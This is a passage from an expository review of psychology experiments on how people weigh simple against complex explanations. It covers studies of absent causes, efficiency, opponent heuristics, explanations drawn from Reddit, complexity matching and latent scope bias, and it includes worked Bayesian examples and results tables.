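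Simplicity can also affect the likelihood, if "simple" means inflexible. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed 202 people ten dots, described as seeds scattered around a hidden flower, and asked which of two flower beds the flower was in. A long, thin bed can account for seeds in many places, so it gives any one place less probability than a bed that is a single spot gives to the places near it. When the seeds are equally close to both beds, Bayes' rule therefore favors the spot, even if the two have equal priors. People also leaned toward the less flexible shape, even when this hurt their performance, and in some versions they did so more strongly than Bayes' rule justifies.

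These results support the view that people sometimes prefer simpler explanations because they weigh up all the ways an explanation could be true. That can't account for the choices about Treda, though, because diseases that always cause certain symptoms have no flexibility to penalize, whether alone or in pairs.

### Overlooking the causes that are absent

In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo examined how people treat the causes an explanation leaves out. Borrowing Sober's terms, they call an explanation agnostic if it leaves open whether other causes are present ("A is present") and atheist if it rules them out ("A is present, and B and C are not"). They hypothesize that people treat atheist explanations as if they were agnostic.

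This makes little difference when causes are rare, because any given cause is probably absent anyway. When causes are common, each absence is improbable, and "A alone" requires two absences while "B and C alone" requires one. The table gives the prior probability of each explanation when all three causes are independent and equally common.

| Base rate of each cause | Type of explanation | One cause | Two causes | Odds of one to two |
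|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Agnostic | 20% | 4% | 5:1 |
| 20% | Atheist | 12.8% | 3.2% | 4:1 |
| 80% | Agnostic | 80% | 64% | 5:4 |
| 80% | Atheist | 3.2% | 12.8% | 1:4 |

With atheist explanations, raising the base rate from 20% to 80% exactly reverses the odds, so the experiments can test people's judgments without requiring them to calculate well. However strongly people favor one cause at 20%, they should favor two causes just as strongly at 80%. People who ignore absent causes would still favor one cause at 80%.

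The first study had 291 participants and concerned a museum's antique clocks. Misplaced spring-plugs make a clock run slow and skip hours, worn gears only make it run slow, and a winding malfunction only makes it skip hours. Each fault affected either 20% or 80% of the clocks, and a picture of 100 clocks showed which faults each one had. The answer options stated which faults were absent, as in "misplaced spring-plugs (not worn gears or a winding malfunction)". Participants answered on a scale from −5 to 5.

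People favored the single fault by 1.8 points when the base rate was 20%, and still favored it by 1.1 points at 80%, even though two faults were then four times as probable. Among the 96 people whose answers could be classified, 43% favored one cause at both base rates, consistent with the agnostic calculation, and only 14% switched to two causes at 80%. The bias remained in a follow-up study that asked people to rate all eight combinations of present and absent causes, which made it hard to overlook that absences count.

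A bias toward one cause could have other origins, such as a stubborn belief that faults are rare. The second and third studies therefore tested whether the bias would shrink when people were prompted to notice the absent causes.

The 389 people in the second study read scenarios such as one about a factory with three machines. In one version, machine A takes both mineral and synthetic oil, B takes mineral oil and C takes synthetic oil. Someone has used both oils today. If A needed refilling, that explains why both were used, whether or not B and C also needed refilling. In the other version, A takes four ounces of oil, B and C take two each, and someone has used exactly four ounces. Refilling A explains this only if B and C were not refilled, because refilling all three would have used eight ounces.

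In the third study, 302 people read about electricity or medicine. In one version of the electricity problem, machine A used 100 watts when it was on, B and C used 50 each, and the factory was using 100 watts. In the other version, every machine was always on, in either high-power or low-power mode. A used 100 watts on high and 10 on low, B and C each used 50 on high and 5 on low, and the factory was using 110 watts. The explanations were then "A is high, B and C are low" and "B and C are high, A is low".

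| Version | Average rating at 20% | Average rating at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Absent causes make no difference (both oils) | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Absent causes would change the result (four ounces) | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Machines on or off | 2.5 | −0.9 |
| Machines in high or low power | 2.2 | −1.9 |

Positive numbers indicate a preference for one cause, and a person who takes absences into account should have two numbers of equal size and opposite sign. Only the last row comes close to this pattern. In the second study, making the absent causes matter weakened the bias. In the third, replacing "off" with a mode that has its own effect removed the bias on average.

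Participants also wrote their own explanations before seeing the options. In the second study, 4% of these explanations mentioned an absent cause when absences made no difference, and 23% did when they mattered. The written explanations showed a bias similar to that in the ratings, so it is unlikely that people were merely confused by the word "not" in the answer options.

The evidence from the high-power and low-power machines is weaker than the table suggests. The hypothesis predicts that the new wording will shift people away from the one-cause answer more at 80% than at 20%. For judgments of posterior probability, the wording did shift people overall, but the shift was significantly larger at 80% only for judgments of prior probability. The new wording also removed the difference in simplicity, since both explanations now name three machines and three modes. A dislike of long explanations,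 or of ones with many parts, could therefore also explain the shift, as Vrantsidis and Lombrozo acknowledge. The result does count against explaining the preference by a belief that all causes are rare, or that they seldom occur together, because neither belief should depend on whether a machine is "off" or "in low-power mode".

People ignore what an explanation says is absent because there is usually too much of it to check. If Alice gets a glass of water because she is thirsty, then she isn't watering her plants or putting out a fire, but nobody checks a list like that before accepting that she is thirsty. Some participants seem to have relied instead on a rule of thumb that fewer causes are better. One rejected the explanation with two causes because it needed "two separate events as opposed to one single event". This rule works well for rare diseases but badly for something like poverty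 in a poor region, where bad schools and unaffordable housing are both common and the absence of either would be surprising.

But ignoring absences can't explain the head start in Lombrozo's experiments, because she had already ignored them in calculating the odds. In the 1:1 version, one disease affects one alien in 15, and the other two each affect about 26%, so those two also occur together in one alien in 15. If the unnamed causes must be absent, the probabilities become about 3.7% for one disease and about 6.2% for two. Someone who reads the options as atheist should therefore choose two diseases, and someone who ignores absences should have no preference. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo note that the students tended to choose one, which neither reading predicts.

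Ignoring absences would therefore explain a shift from 5:3 against the single disease to even odds. Something else must explain the further shift to the fourfold advantage, and why some students chose one disease when two were ten times as probable on the agnostic reading.

### Explanations as methods

People like to achieve things with few steps, and perhaps they like explanations with few causes for the same reason. Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison (2024) tested this idea in *Doing things efficiently*, using seven experiments with 2,820 people in total. They preregistered all seven, recording their plans before collecting data. Participants learned of a simple and a complex way something could happen. Some chose the more appealing explanation of why it had happened, and others chose the more appealing way to make it happen.

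*Brain Lessons*, Rost's article for trial lawyers, quotes some of the questions. In these, Gozo flies are usually gray, but they turn purple if they eat both alion and balion, or if they eat calion. One group had to explain why a certain fly was purple, and the other had to say what they would feed a fly to turn it purple. People preferred the simple option in both roles when they had no statistics, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions*.

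The other accounts don't easily explain this result. The person feeding the fly has no hidden cause to infer, so the number of foods can't be a cue to which food the fly ate. Absent causes aren't involved either. Preferring one food to two makes sense because it saves effort. Sehl and colleagues argue that explanations work similarly, since an explanation is meant to say what caused the outcome, and naming fewer causes does this more efficiently.

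But two similar preferences can have different sources. One food is less trouble than two, while a fly that ate calion is probably more common than a fly that ate both alion and balion. People who don't value efficiency in explanations could therefore give the same answers because the single cause seems more likely. The experiments that supplied statistics challenge this alternative more strongly.

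In one of them, Tulver rocks are gray and smooth. Ancon turns them purple 90% of the time, bancon makes them rough 90% of the time, and cancon does both 65% of the time. If ancon and bancon work independently, using both makes the rocks purple and rough 81% of the time, so anyone who cares only about success should use both. Rost reports that when the complex option was more reliable, people became more likely to choose it, both as a method and as an explanation. According to the abstract, statistics often weakened or reversed the preference for simple causes in both kinds of judgment.

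The ratio of 81% to 65% is only the likelihood ratio, and which explanation is more probable also depends on how often rocks meet these molecules. If each molecule reaches the same share of rocks, independently of the others, ancon and bancon together are the more probable explanation only when that share is above about 80% (0.65 ÷ 0.81). At an exposure rate of 20%, cancon would be four times as probable as the pair. So people who explain a purple, rough rock by the pair because the pair is more reliable are judging the explanation as if they were choosing how to make such a rock. Sehl and colleagues' account predicts this, whereas a fixed bonus for fewer causes would have the opposite effect. Choosing the pair isn't strictly a mistake, though, because participants were asked which explanation was most "appealing".

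Some of the experiments also gave information about how common the causes were. In the University of Waterloo statement *Simplicity is key to understanding and achieving goals*, Sehl says that causes became more appealing in both roles as they became more common and more reliable. This again fits a shared mechanism but doesn't prove one, since a common cause is more probable as an explanation, while a common ingredient may be easier to get.

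### Where the predictions differ

These accounts are largely compatible. Counting only the causes that are present is an easy way to estimate probability, and it ranks explanations correctly whenever causes are about equally rare. A person could use that count as a cue, forget to consider the absent causes, and also like the resulting explanation for its simplicity. The accounts make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

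For instance, it should matter whether there is an effect to explain. In their clock study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo asked some people which faults a randomly chosen clock was more likely to have, without mentioning slow running or skipped hours. Because the faults always produce their effects, the correct odds are the same as for a clock with both problems. Yet when the faults had a base rate of 20%, people favored the single fault by 0.8 points for a random clock and 1.8 points for a clock with both problems. Ignoring absences doesn't by itself predict this difference. It can be predicted by an efficiency account, since a random clock gives people no outcome to bring about, or by the idea that people use simplicity as a direct cue to the posterior probability. The difference appeared again in the second study but was not significant in the third.

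Which causes people count should also depend on why they prefer fewer. Most participants in Pacer and Lombrozo's experiments preferred an explanation with three causes, only one of them unexplained, to one with two unexplained causes. Someone who wants to describe what happened in as few words as possible should prefer the two causes, but someone who wants to make it happen should prefer the three, because giving Treda Hummel's disease might cause the other two diseases, whereas the alternative requires giving two diseases separately. The comparison with methods therefore fits this result better than Sehl and colleagues' remark about naming fewer causes does. People would also count unexplained causes if they were using the number of causes as a cue to probability, because unexplained causes would have to occur together by chance.

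All of these accounts have trouble if people are responding to something other than the number of causes. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* concludes that people may instead prefer explanations that are easier to process. *In defense of epicycles* (2023) similarly draws on research on perception, learning and reasoning to argue that people prefer simpler hypotheses only when those are also easier to process. Ease of processing would explain why supplying the numbers reduces the preference in probability judgments, and why the bias vanished in the high-power and low-power version, where the two explanations were equally long.

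*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies, with 766 participants, in which people told to aim for accuracy used simplicity more than people told to aim for efficiency. They generally combined it with the probabilities instead of using it as a substitute. Those who used it were slower and more accurate. These findings count against the idea that people look at the number of causes mainly to save themselves work, since hurrying people should then make them rely on simplicity more. They don't contradict Sehl and colleagues' finding, because "efficiency" here refers to the judging, while Sehl and colleagues mean the economy of the explanation itself. The link with accuracy is less informative, since relying on simplicity can only help on problems where the simpler explanation is usually the right one.

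## When do people prefer explanations with more causes?

An explanation with one cause can be too simple for the facts. Suppose a patient is sneezing and has a stomach ache. The patient might have a cold, which is common but rarely comes with a stomach ache. Or the patient might have both an allergy and a stomach virus. Few people have both at once, but many of those who do will sneeze and have a stomach ache. The two-cause explanation is more probable only if its higher likelihood outweighs the cold's higher prior.

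This example comes from *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019). Johnson and colleagues propose that people who can't work out these probabilities guess them from the number of causes. People take fewer causes as a sign of a high prior, and more causes as a sign of a high likelihood, meaning a good fit to the data. The researchers call these two rules of thumb opponent heuristics because one favors simpler explanations and the other favors more complex ones.

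Both rules have some basis in Bayes' rule. Suppose a plane has crashed, and each part fails once in 1,000 flights. A failed landing system is then 1,000 times as probable as the failure of both the wings and the engine. Now suppose black smoke also came out of the engine before the crash. If a failed landing system leads to both a crash and smoke only once in 10,000 cases, and the double failure always does, the odds of the single failure against the double one become 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10, so the explanation with two causes is now ten times as probable.

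An account with two opposing rules could explain almost any result after the fact, unless it predicts when each rule will be stronger. Johnson and colleagues predict that the preference for one cause will weaken when causes don't always produce their effects, and that it will be weaker for social events than for physical ones.

### Guessing the prior and the fit

In the first study, people read about invented diseases in elves and other imaginary creatures. A Yewlie infection can cause feverish muffets and wrinkled ears, Hepz's disease can cause feverish muffets, and Aeona's syndrome can cause wrinkled ears. The story gave no frequencies. To measure priors, one group judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have only the Yewlie infection or both of the other diseases. To measure likelihoods, another group judged whether an elf with only the Yewlie infection or an elf with both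 of the other diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms.

Answers were on a scale from −5 (one disease) to 5 (two diseases). The average was −2.19 for the prior and 1.41 for the likelihood, so people thought one disease was more common but two were more likely to produce the symptoms. Measured in standard deviations from the neutral midpoint, the effect was about twice as large for priors (*d* = 1.23) as for likelihoods (*d* = 0.60).

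The story gives no reason to think that two diseases fit the symptoms better than one. If every disease causes each of its symptoms 80% of the time, independently, then both symptoms occur in 64% of cases, whether the elf has the one disease that causes both or the two diseases that cause one each. But the infection's two symptoms are described in separate sentences, and some readers may have concluded that it usually causes one or the other, not both. This fits Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's finding that the result depends partly on wording.

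In a follow-up, 173 people rated each explanation separately, from 0 to 10, for a particular elf. They still gave the single disease a much higher prior (5.5 versus 3.0), but they rated the two diseases only slightly higher on likelihood (7.5 versus 7.1, *d* = 0.23). The complexity rule therefore seems real but weak, at least for invented diseases.

### Curves that seem to fit better

The idea that complexity makes an explanation seem to fit better came from earlier experiments on graphs. Johnson, Jin and Keil (2014), in *Simplicity and Goodness-of-Fit in Explanation*, showed 75 people 16 scatterplots of two invented properties of minerals. For each plot, people chose one of four curves, from a straight line (degree 1) to a curve that can change direction up to three times (degree 4). Each was the best-fitting curve of its degree, so the more complex ones always came closer to the dots. But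 some of the scatter was random noise, and a curve that follows the noise predicts new data badly.

Statisticians handle this trade-off with criteria that reward a close fit and penalize each additional parameter. Degree 2 was best by these criteria for half the plots and degree 3 for the other half, an average of 2.5. People chose an average degree of 2.72. The excess came from the plots where degree 2 was correct, where people chose 2.59 on average. They chose slightly too simple a curve where degree 3 was correct, with an average of 2.85.

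Next, the experimenters moved the dots so that the simpler curves fit slightly better. Another 65 people saw the same curves and chose an average degree of 2.12, so they were not picking complex curves regardless of the data. Still, many people passed over the straight line, even though it was now both the simplest option and the best fit.

A third experiment suggests why. People rated how closely each curve followed the moved dots, from 0 to 100. Straight lines averaged 51.5, curves of degrees 2 and 3 averaged 54, and curves of degree 4 averaged 52.5, although the lines actually fit best. Curves that looked more complex got higher ratings than their actual fit warranted. The illusion is small, at less than three points.

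A curve's degree is also a different kind of complexity from the number of causes. A curved relationship between two properties of a mineral has no more causes than a straight one, but it is more flexible. When Piasini and colleagues tested flexibility with flower beds, people leaned toward the less flexible shape. Johnson and colleagues also cite research in which people who drew curves through scatterplots made them too simple. So people don't generally prefer complex curves, even if complexity sometimes makes a curve seem to fit the data better than it does.

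### When causes don't always work

In Lombrozo's problems about Treda, both explanations fit perfectly, so people have nothing to estimate with the complexity rule. Johnson and colleagues tested what happens when diseases cause symptoms less reliably. They gave 66 people four versions of the problem and asked which explanation was most satisfying. The ratings again ran from −5 for one disease to 5 for two.

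| How often each of the two diseases causes its symptom | How often the single disease causes both symptoms | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | −3.81 |
| 90% | 80% | −3.00 |
| 80% | 65% | −2.50 |
| 70% | 50% | −2.48 |

The percentages for the single disease are lower to keep the comparison fair. If two diseases each cause their symptom 90% of the time, both symptoms appear about 81% of the time, which is close to the single disease's 80%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 in every row, so the ratings should all be the same. Instead, the preference for one disease weakened as predicted, though it stayed strong.

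People may have been drawn to the larger numbers, since 90% looks better than 80%. Johnson and colleagues reply that the gap between the two columns keeps growing, from 0 to 10, 15 and then 20 points, so the ratings should have kept changing too. But the ratings did change through most of the table. They moved by 0.81 when the gap grew from 0 to 10 points and by 0.50 when it grew from 10 to 15, which is about what a preference for larger numbers predicts. Only the last row, where the gap is 20 points, is evidence against this explanation.

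Harder arithmetic may instead have made people less sure of themselves, so they moved their ratings toward the middle of the scale. Because the ratings stayed on the one-cause side in all four versions, this would look the same as a pull toward two causes.

Rating the explanations separately helps to tell these possibilities apart, because the complexity rule should make the two diseases seem more probable. In a follow-up with 415 people, the stories stated that the diseases were independent and equally common. When causes became unreliable, the average probability for the single disease fell from 76.5% to 70.5%, while the average for the two diseases stayed at about 50%. In a further experiment, the average for the two diseases rose from 38% to 45%. The follow-up seems to show that people lost confidence in the single cause, and only the further experiment seems to show that they found the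 more complex explanation more probable.

The complexity rule should matter most when people are not given percentages. Johnson and colleagues tested this by replacing the percentages with the phrase "many, but not all". The average rating was −3.57 when causes always worked, −2.00 with stated percentages and −2.90 with the vague phrase, so the vague phrase moved people back toward one cause. This shift is reasonable, because if "many" means 80% for every disease, the single disease produces both symptoms 80% of the time and the two diseases do so only 64% of the time. The single disease is therefore the better fit, which makes the experiment a poor test of the rule.

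In the third study of the main series, 99 people assigned probabilities to one-, two- and three-disease explanations that each accounted for an elf's three symptoms. The averages were 68%, 21% and 13% when the diseases "always" caused their symptoms, and 63%, 24% and 14% when they "sometimes" did. This shift is small but notable, because "sometimes" has the same problem as "many". If it means 90% of the time for every disease, one disease produces all the symptoms 90% of the time and three diseases do so 73% of the time, so the shift should have been toward the one-disease explanation.

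Johnson and colleagues also compared these answers with a benchmark of 54%, 30% and 16%, and concluded that people gave too much weight to one disease. The benchmark comes from setting the three probabilities to *p*, *p*² and *p*³ and requiring them to add up to 100%, which implies that each disease affects 54% of elves. If the diseases were rarer, people would have given one disease too little weight. For example, if each disease affected 10% of elves, scaling *p*, *p*² and *p*³ to add up to 100% would give 90%, 9% and 1%. The study is better evidence that reliability matters than that people oversimplify.

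### Ultraviolet waves and volleyball teams

People generally think that physical events have few causes and social events have many. Johnson and colleagues therefore wrote twelve problems with the same structure as the elf problem, three each about physical, biological, artificial and social things. In a physical problem, ultraviolet waves show frequency oscillations and irregular feedback, and the "UV scatter effect" can cause both. In a social problem, a volleyball team has good teamwork and positive reinforcement. "Collective flourishing" can cause both, or mutual trust can cause the teamwork and "precision leadership" can cause the reinforcement.

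In the fourth study, 174 people judged either the priors or the likelihoods. In the fifth, 390 people chose the most likely explanation, with causes that either always worked or worked 80% to 90% of the time. A separate group of 73 people said whether they would expect each kind of event to have one cause or several. All these scales run from −5 (one cause) to 5 (more than one).

| Subject | Prior | Likelihood | Explanation chosen, reliable causes | Explanation chosen, unreliable causes | General expectation |
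|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | −1.11 | 0.10 | −2.76 | −2.15 | −0.26 |
| Biological | −0.90 | 0.29 | −2.59 | −2.15 | 1.62 |
| Artifacts | −0.75 | 0.75 | −2.32 | −1.81 | −0.79 |
| Social | 0.08 | 1.00 | −1.81 | −1.22 | 2.97 |

The preference for one cause was weakest for social problems in every comparison. Artifacts, which included robots and so come closest to AI systems, fell between physical and social problems. The preference was also about half a point weaker for each type of problem when the causes were unreliable.

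But people still preferred one cause in all eight conditions of the fifth study. This is a problem for the account, because people in the fourth study had no preference when judging the priors of social explanations and favored two causes when judging the likelihoods. Combining those judgments should have produced an overall preference for two causes. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the percentages stated in the fifth study kept people from using complexity to guess how well an explanation fit the evidence, which would mean that people easily stop relying on this rule.

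The social result may also have little to do with a preference for complexity. People may simply believe that the causes of teamwork are more common than the causes of odd ultraviolet waves. In the elf problem, the single-cause option said the elf had "only" the Yewlie infection. If an option rules out other causes in this way, a single cause is no more probable than several once each cause affects half the population. Someone who thinks that about half of volleyball teams have mutual trust, good leadership and so on should therefore rate the priors as equal, and the average rating was close to that.

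Johnson and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They found that people's general expectations about the number of causes were linked to the explanations they chose, mostly through the priors. This link fits the physical and social problems well, but the others less well. People expected artifacts to have the fewest causes and biological events to have several, yet they preferred single causes more strongly in biology than for artifacts. Each subject area had only three problems, so peculiarities of individual stories could have produced some of these differences.

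Expectations about social causes may also vary between cultures. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo cite research in which people from East Asian cultures were more likely to attribute someone's behavior to both character and situation. It is unknown whether this difference extends to explanations involving elves or clocks.

### Explanations from Reddit

In everyday life, people more often judge a single answer to a question than choose between rival diagnoses. In 2017, Jeffrey Zemla and three colleagues studied such judgments using 24 answers to eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy. The answers came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations. Each of 235 people read one answer and rated its quality, complexity and many other attributes.

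More complex answers got higher quality ratings, however the researchers measured complexity. For one measure, they diagrammed each answer's causes and counted the ones that the answer left unexplained, the count that mattered in Pacer and Lombrozo's experiments. The correlation with quality was 0.64 for the number of unexplained causes, 0.60 for the number of words and 0.49 for rated complexity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

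These measures capture different things, since an answer can describe one cause at great length or list four in a sentence, and a reader may call either one complex. All three were also correlated with how well written people found the answers. When the researchers analyzed length, number of causes and perceived writing quality together, length no longer predicted the quality of the answer. The link between number of causes and quality fell to 0.43 and was no longer statistically significant, although 24 answers are too few to rule it out.

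A second experiment varied the number of causes directly. One of its six questions was why China's population kept growing despite the one-child policy. One answer was that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could afford the fines. A third combined the first two. Ninety people each read one answer to every question, and 75 gave the combined answers higher ratings on average than the separate ones. For three of the questions, the combined answer was rated significantly higher than the better of its two parts, and it never did worse.

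Joining two answers adds causes, but it also adds words and details, so the experiment can't show which of these additions people liked. More importantly, both answers can be true. Exempt families and longer lives can both add to a population, and an answer that mentions both leaves out less. Lombrozo's students had to decide which of two explanations was true of one alien, whereas these readers judged how good an answer was.

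Adding a claim never makes an answer more probable, so the joined answer could not have won if readers had been asked which answer was more likely to be true. But they seem to have taken the stated causes for granted. For example, they accepted longer lives as part of the reason for China's population growth, though the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. Zemla and his colleagues concluded that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. In Bayesian terms, the readers judged answers by their likelihood and ignored the prior.

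Before seeing an answer, readers also said that a good one should include more than one cause, and the joined answers usually contained even more causes than they had asked for. Readers had reason to expect several causes, because an accurate explanation of many behaviors has to include both genes and environment, as the Psychonomic Society's commentary on this research, *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, points out.

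*The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports a related preference. Suppose two seedlings get water but only one gets light, and only that one grows. Light is the contrast factor because it differs between the seedlings, but growth requires both light and water. In situations like this, people preferred to name the whole set of factors sufficient for the effect. This is compatible with preferring one cause over two when one is enough, because light alone would not have made the seedling grow.

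### Explaining how a cause works

Many of the Reddit answers described how their causes worked, which the story of Treda never does. "Smoking causes cancer" names a cause, and adding that chemicals in smoke damage DNA describes a mechanism. Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations*, tested whether describing mechanisms affects people's preference for explanations with more causes.

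Across five experiments, people were less inclined to favor explanations with fewer causes when the explanations included mechanisms. Zemla and colleagues argue that people often judge competing explanations by how probable they are, but that mechanisms give them another basis for judging them. An explanation with more causes has more links between causes and effects, so it has more places to describe how something works, and people who read it feel they understand more.

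This could explain part of the difference between the Reddit answers and the alien diseases. It also means that adding causes and adding mechanisms are separate ways to make an explanation more complex, and the appeal of one depends on the other. Listing three causes without mechanisms may add little to an explanation's appeal. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo cite these experiments among several that found conditions that weaken the preference for one cause, but note that such conditions rarely reverse it.

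### Longer explanations for complicated events

Perhaps people prefer more causes for China's population than for an alien's two symptoms because they want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, tested this idea in four studies. In the first, 286 people read four short stories, such as one about a university having a great year. Some versions gave one detail, such as the university entering a national top twenty, and others gave three. People expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex when the story had three details (5.59 versus 4.95 on a nine-point scale).

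Participants might have taken the longer stories as a hint that a longer explanation was wanted, so another study kept the number of details at two and varied whether they agreed. Participants thought a university that had entered the top twenty but had bad news elsewhere needed a more complex explanation than one with only good news or only bad news, with ratings of 5.67 and 5.15 respectively.

When 201 other people wrote their own explanations, those for the three-detail stories were longer, averaging 31 words against 26, and independent raters found them more complex. But they named about the same number of causes, averaging 1.29 against 1.26, a difference well within chance.

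Across the written explanations, raters' complexity scores correlated more strongly with the number of words (0.87) than with the number of causes (0.45). When people prefer explanations they rate as complex, they may therefore be responding largely to length and detail. Someone who wants a detailed explanation could still want it to have only one cause.

In the remaining study, 523 people rated how satisfying some of these written explanations were. Each extra point of rated complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for the three-detail stories and by 0.24 points for the one-detail stories. People cared more about complexity when the event was complicated, as the matching idea predicts. But if they wanted simple explanations for simple events, complexity should have lowered satisfaction for the one-detail stories instead of raising it. The study also didn't control for the quality of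 the explanations, and people who wrote more may also have written better.

Lim and Oppenheimer thought that opponent heuristics might explain matching, because a complicated event has more features to account for, so a simple explanation is less likely to fit it. In an early test, people did judge simpler explanations to be more probable beforehand but a worse fit. Further studies designed to test this trade-off gave results that Lim and Oppenheimer call "uninterpretable", and they say they have no satisfying explanation for matching.

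### When either cause would be enough

A preference for explanations with more causes would conflict with Lombrozo's results only if the explanations were rivals and differed mainly in how many causes they named. Liquin and Lombrozo come closest to this case. Their participants read one simple and one complex explanation, and the arrangement of the causes varied.

People preferred fewer causes most strongly in an arrangement like Treda's. In another arrangement, the two causes produced a single effect only in combination, like the two foods that together turn a Gozo fly purple. Here people modestly preferred the explanation with one cause. In the last arrangement, either of the two causes could produce the single effect alone, and people preferred the explanation with both.

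This is surprising because the additional cause is least needed in the last arrangement. Suppose a lawn is wet. A burst pipe could explain this, and so could rain together with a sprinkler. Since either the rain or the sprinkler alone would have been enough, one of them is a surplus cause of the kind Ockham and Newton objected to.

A second sufficient cause improves the fit if causes are unreliable. If rain and the sprinkler each wet the lawn half the time, independently, both fail a quarter of the time, so the lawn is wet in 75% of cases. A burst pipe that is equally unreliable wets it in 50%. But this advantage is usually too small to make up for the lower prior. If each cause has a base rate of 10%, the prior is 8.1% for the pipe alone and 0.9% for rain and the sprinkler without the pipe. Multiplying by the likelihoods gives about 4.1% and 0.7%, so the pipe is six times as probable. With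 causes this unreliable, rain and the sprinkler together become the more probable explanation only when the base rates exceed 40%.

People who prefer two causes for the wet lawn may therefore be giving the fit too much weight, as the readers of the Reddit answers did. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suggest that causes which add to each other's effects, like several risk factors for one disease, explain many of the preferences for complexity in more realistic studies. If people think a second cause makes the effect more certain, and don't consider how rarely the two causes occur together, they will prefer more causes even when choosing between rival explanations.

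Liquin and Lombrozo found support for this view when they stated the base rates and likelihoods and matched them. People could then no longer assume that two causes fit better, and their preference for two causes sometimes became a preference for one. The preference for one cause in the other arrangements also weakened. Both preferences seem to depend partly on what people assume about probabilities they haven't been told.

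## Do people mark down explanations that predict unchecked effects?

There was good reason to expect that people would prefer explanations that predict more effects. Thagard recommended the hypothesis that explains more of the evidence, and people in Read and Marcus-Newhall's experiment liked the idea that pregnancy caused all of Cheryl's symptoms. Khemlani and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by Preston and Epley, who found that people consider a belief more meaningful and important when it can explain a wider variety of observations.

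Those findings concern effects that people have observed. Khemlani and colleagues were the first to test how people judge explanations that predict effects nobody has checked. In most of the experiments, people preferred the narrow explanation, which predicts fewer unchecked effects. Probability theory favors neither explanation if both are equally common and fit the observations equally well. People might have preferred the broad explanation because it could account for later observations. *Cognition as Sense-Making* (Johnson, 2017) points out that Karl Popper's philosophy of science also favors hypotheses that make more testable predictions.

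### Lumps, spots and bumps

Khemlani and colleagues recruited people online and asked them to work out which spell had caused a victim's symptoms, using a setting from the Harry Potter novels to keep them interested. In one problem, the spell Delimenta causes lumps and spots, while Homorula causes lumps, spots and bumps. Nothing else is known to cause these symptoms. Daryl has lumps, but we don't know whether he also has spots or bumps. Either spell would explain the lumps, but Delimenta is the narrow explanation because it predicts one unchecked symptom, whereas Homorula predicts two.

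Each person solved four problems of this kind and four control problems, in which only the broad explanation could account for the observed symptoms. If Daryl has bumps, for example, the cause must be Homorula.

In the first experiment, people typed an answer to the question "What is the most satisfying explanation for Daryl's symptoms?", so they could name both spells or decline to choose. The table shows results for this and the later experiments, without the control problems. Ratings range from −3 (very unlikely) to 3 (very likely).

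| Version | People | Type of answer | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spells | 30 | Typed | 72% | 7% |
| Spells, with a reason why some symptoms are unknown | 31 | Ratings | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| The same, without control problems | 15 | Ratings | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| Spells with equal base rates | 26 | Forced choice | 80% | 20% |
| Blood tests | 25 | Ratings | 0.85 | 0.40 |
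| Everyday events | 37 | Choice of four | 64% | 36% |

The other 21% of typed answers favored neither spell. On the control problems, 95% of answers named the broad explanation. The same people therefore favored the broad spell when someone had observed the extra symptom and the narrow spell when nobody had checked for it.

Lumps and bumps are easy to see, so people may have assumed that someone would have noticed if Daryl had bumps. The next version explained why information was missing. Participants were examining the victim from another room, using a spell called Analytica that reveals only some symptoms. They rated how likely it was that each spell had been cast. The narrow spell still got higher ratings, but the gap was only 0.39 points on a scale spanning six points.

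The control problems could have created that gap. Their answer was always the broad spell, so people might have favored the narrow one on the other problems to balance their answers. When Khemlani and colleagues dropped the control problems and tested 15 new people, the gap grew to 0.80 points.

In Experiment 1c, the researchers tested whether people had understood the Analytica instructions by asking another group how likely the victim was to have various unchecked symptoms. The average rating was 1.25 for symptoms that both spells cause and 0.03 for symptoms that only the broad spell causes. The second rating is almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, which is correct if the spells are equally likely. People therefore did not treat an unknown symptom as an absent one.

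This makes the preference harder to understand, because anyone who thinks Delimenta is the more likely spell should also think that Daryl probably doesn't have bumps. Different people answered the two questions, so the experiments can't show whether the same person would give both answers.

The 1.25 is also surprisingly low, since either spell would have caused the symptom. Some people may have read "causes" as "can cause", which could make a preference for the narrow spell sensible. Sussman, Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2013), in *Latent scope bias in categorization*, compare an urn of three red and three green balls with an urn that also has three yellow balls. If someone draws a red ball from one of them, it more likely came from the first urn, because half of that urn's balls are red and only a third of the other's are. Similarly, if each spell produces only one or two of its possible symptoms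 in each victim, the spell with more possible symptoms is less likely to produce lumps.

Experiment 1d ruled out this interpretation by specifying that each spell "always causes" its symptoms. It also specified that both spells were cast equally often, since participants might have assumed that the one with more symptoms was rarer. When forced to choose the more likely spell, participants chose the narrow one 80% of the time. This figure doesn't mean that they felt strongly, because a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large majority, and the ratings suggest that they didn't feel strongly.

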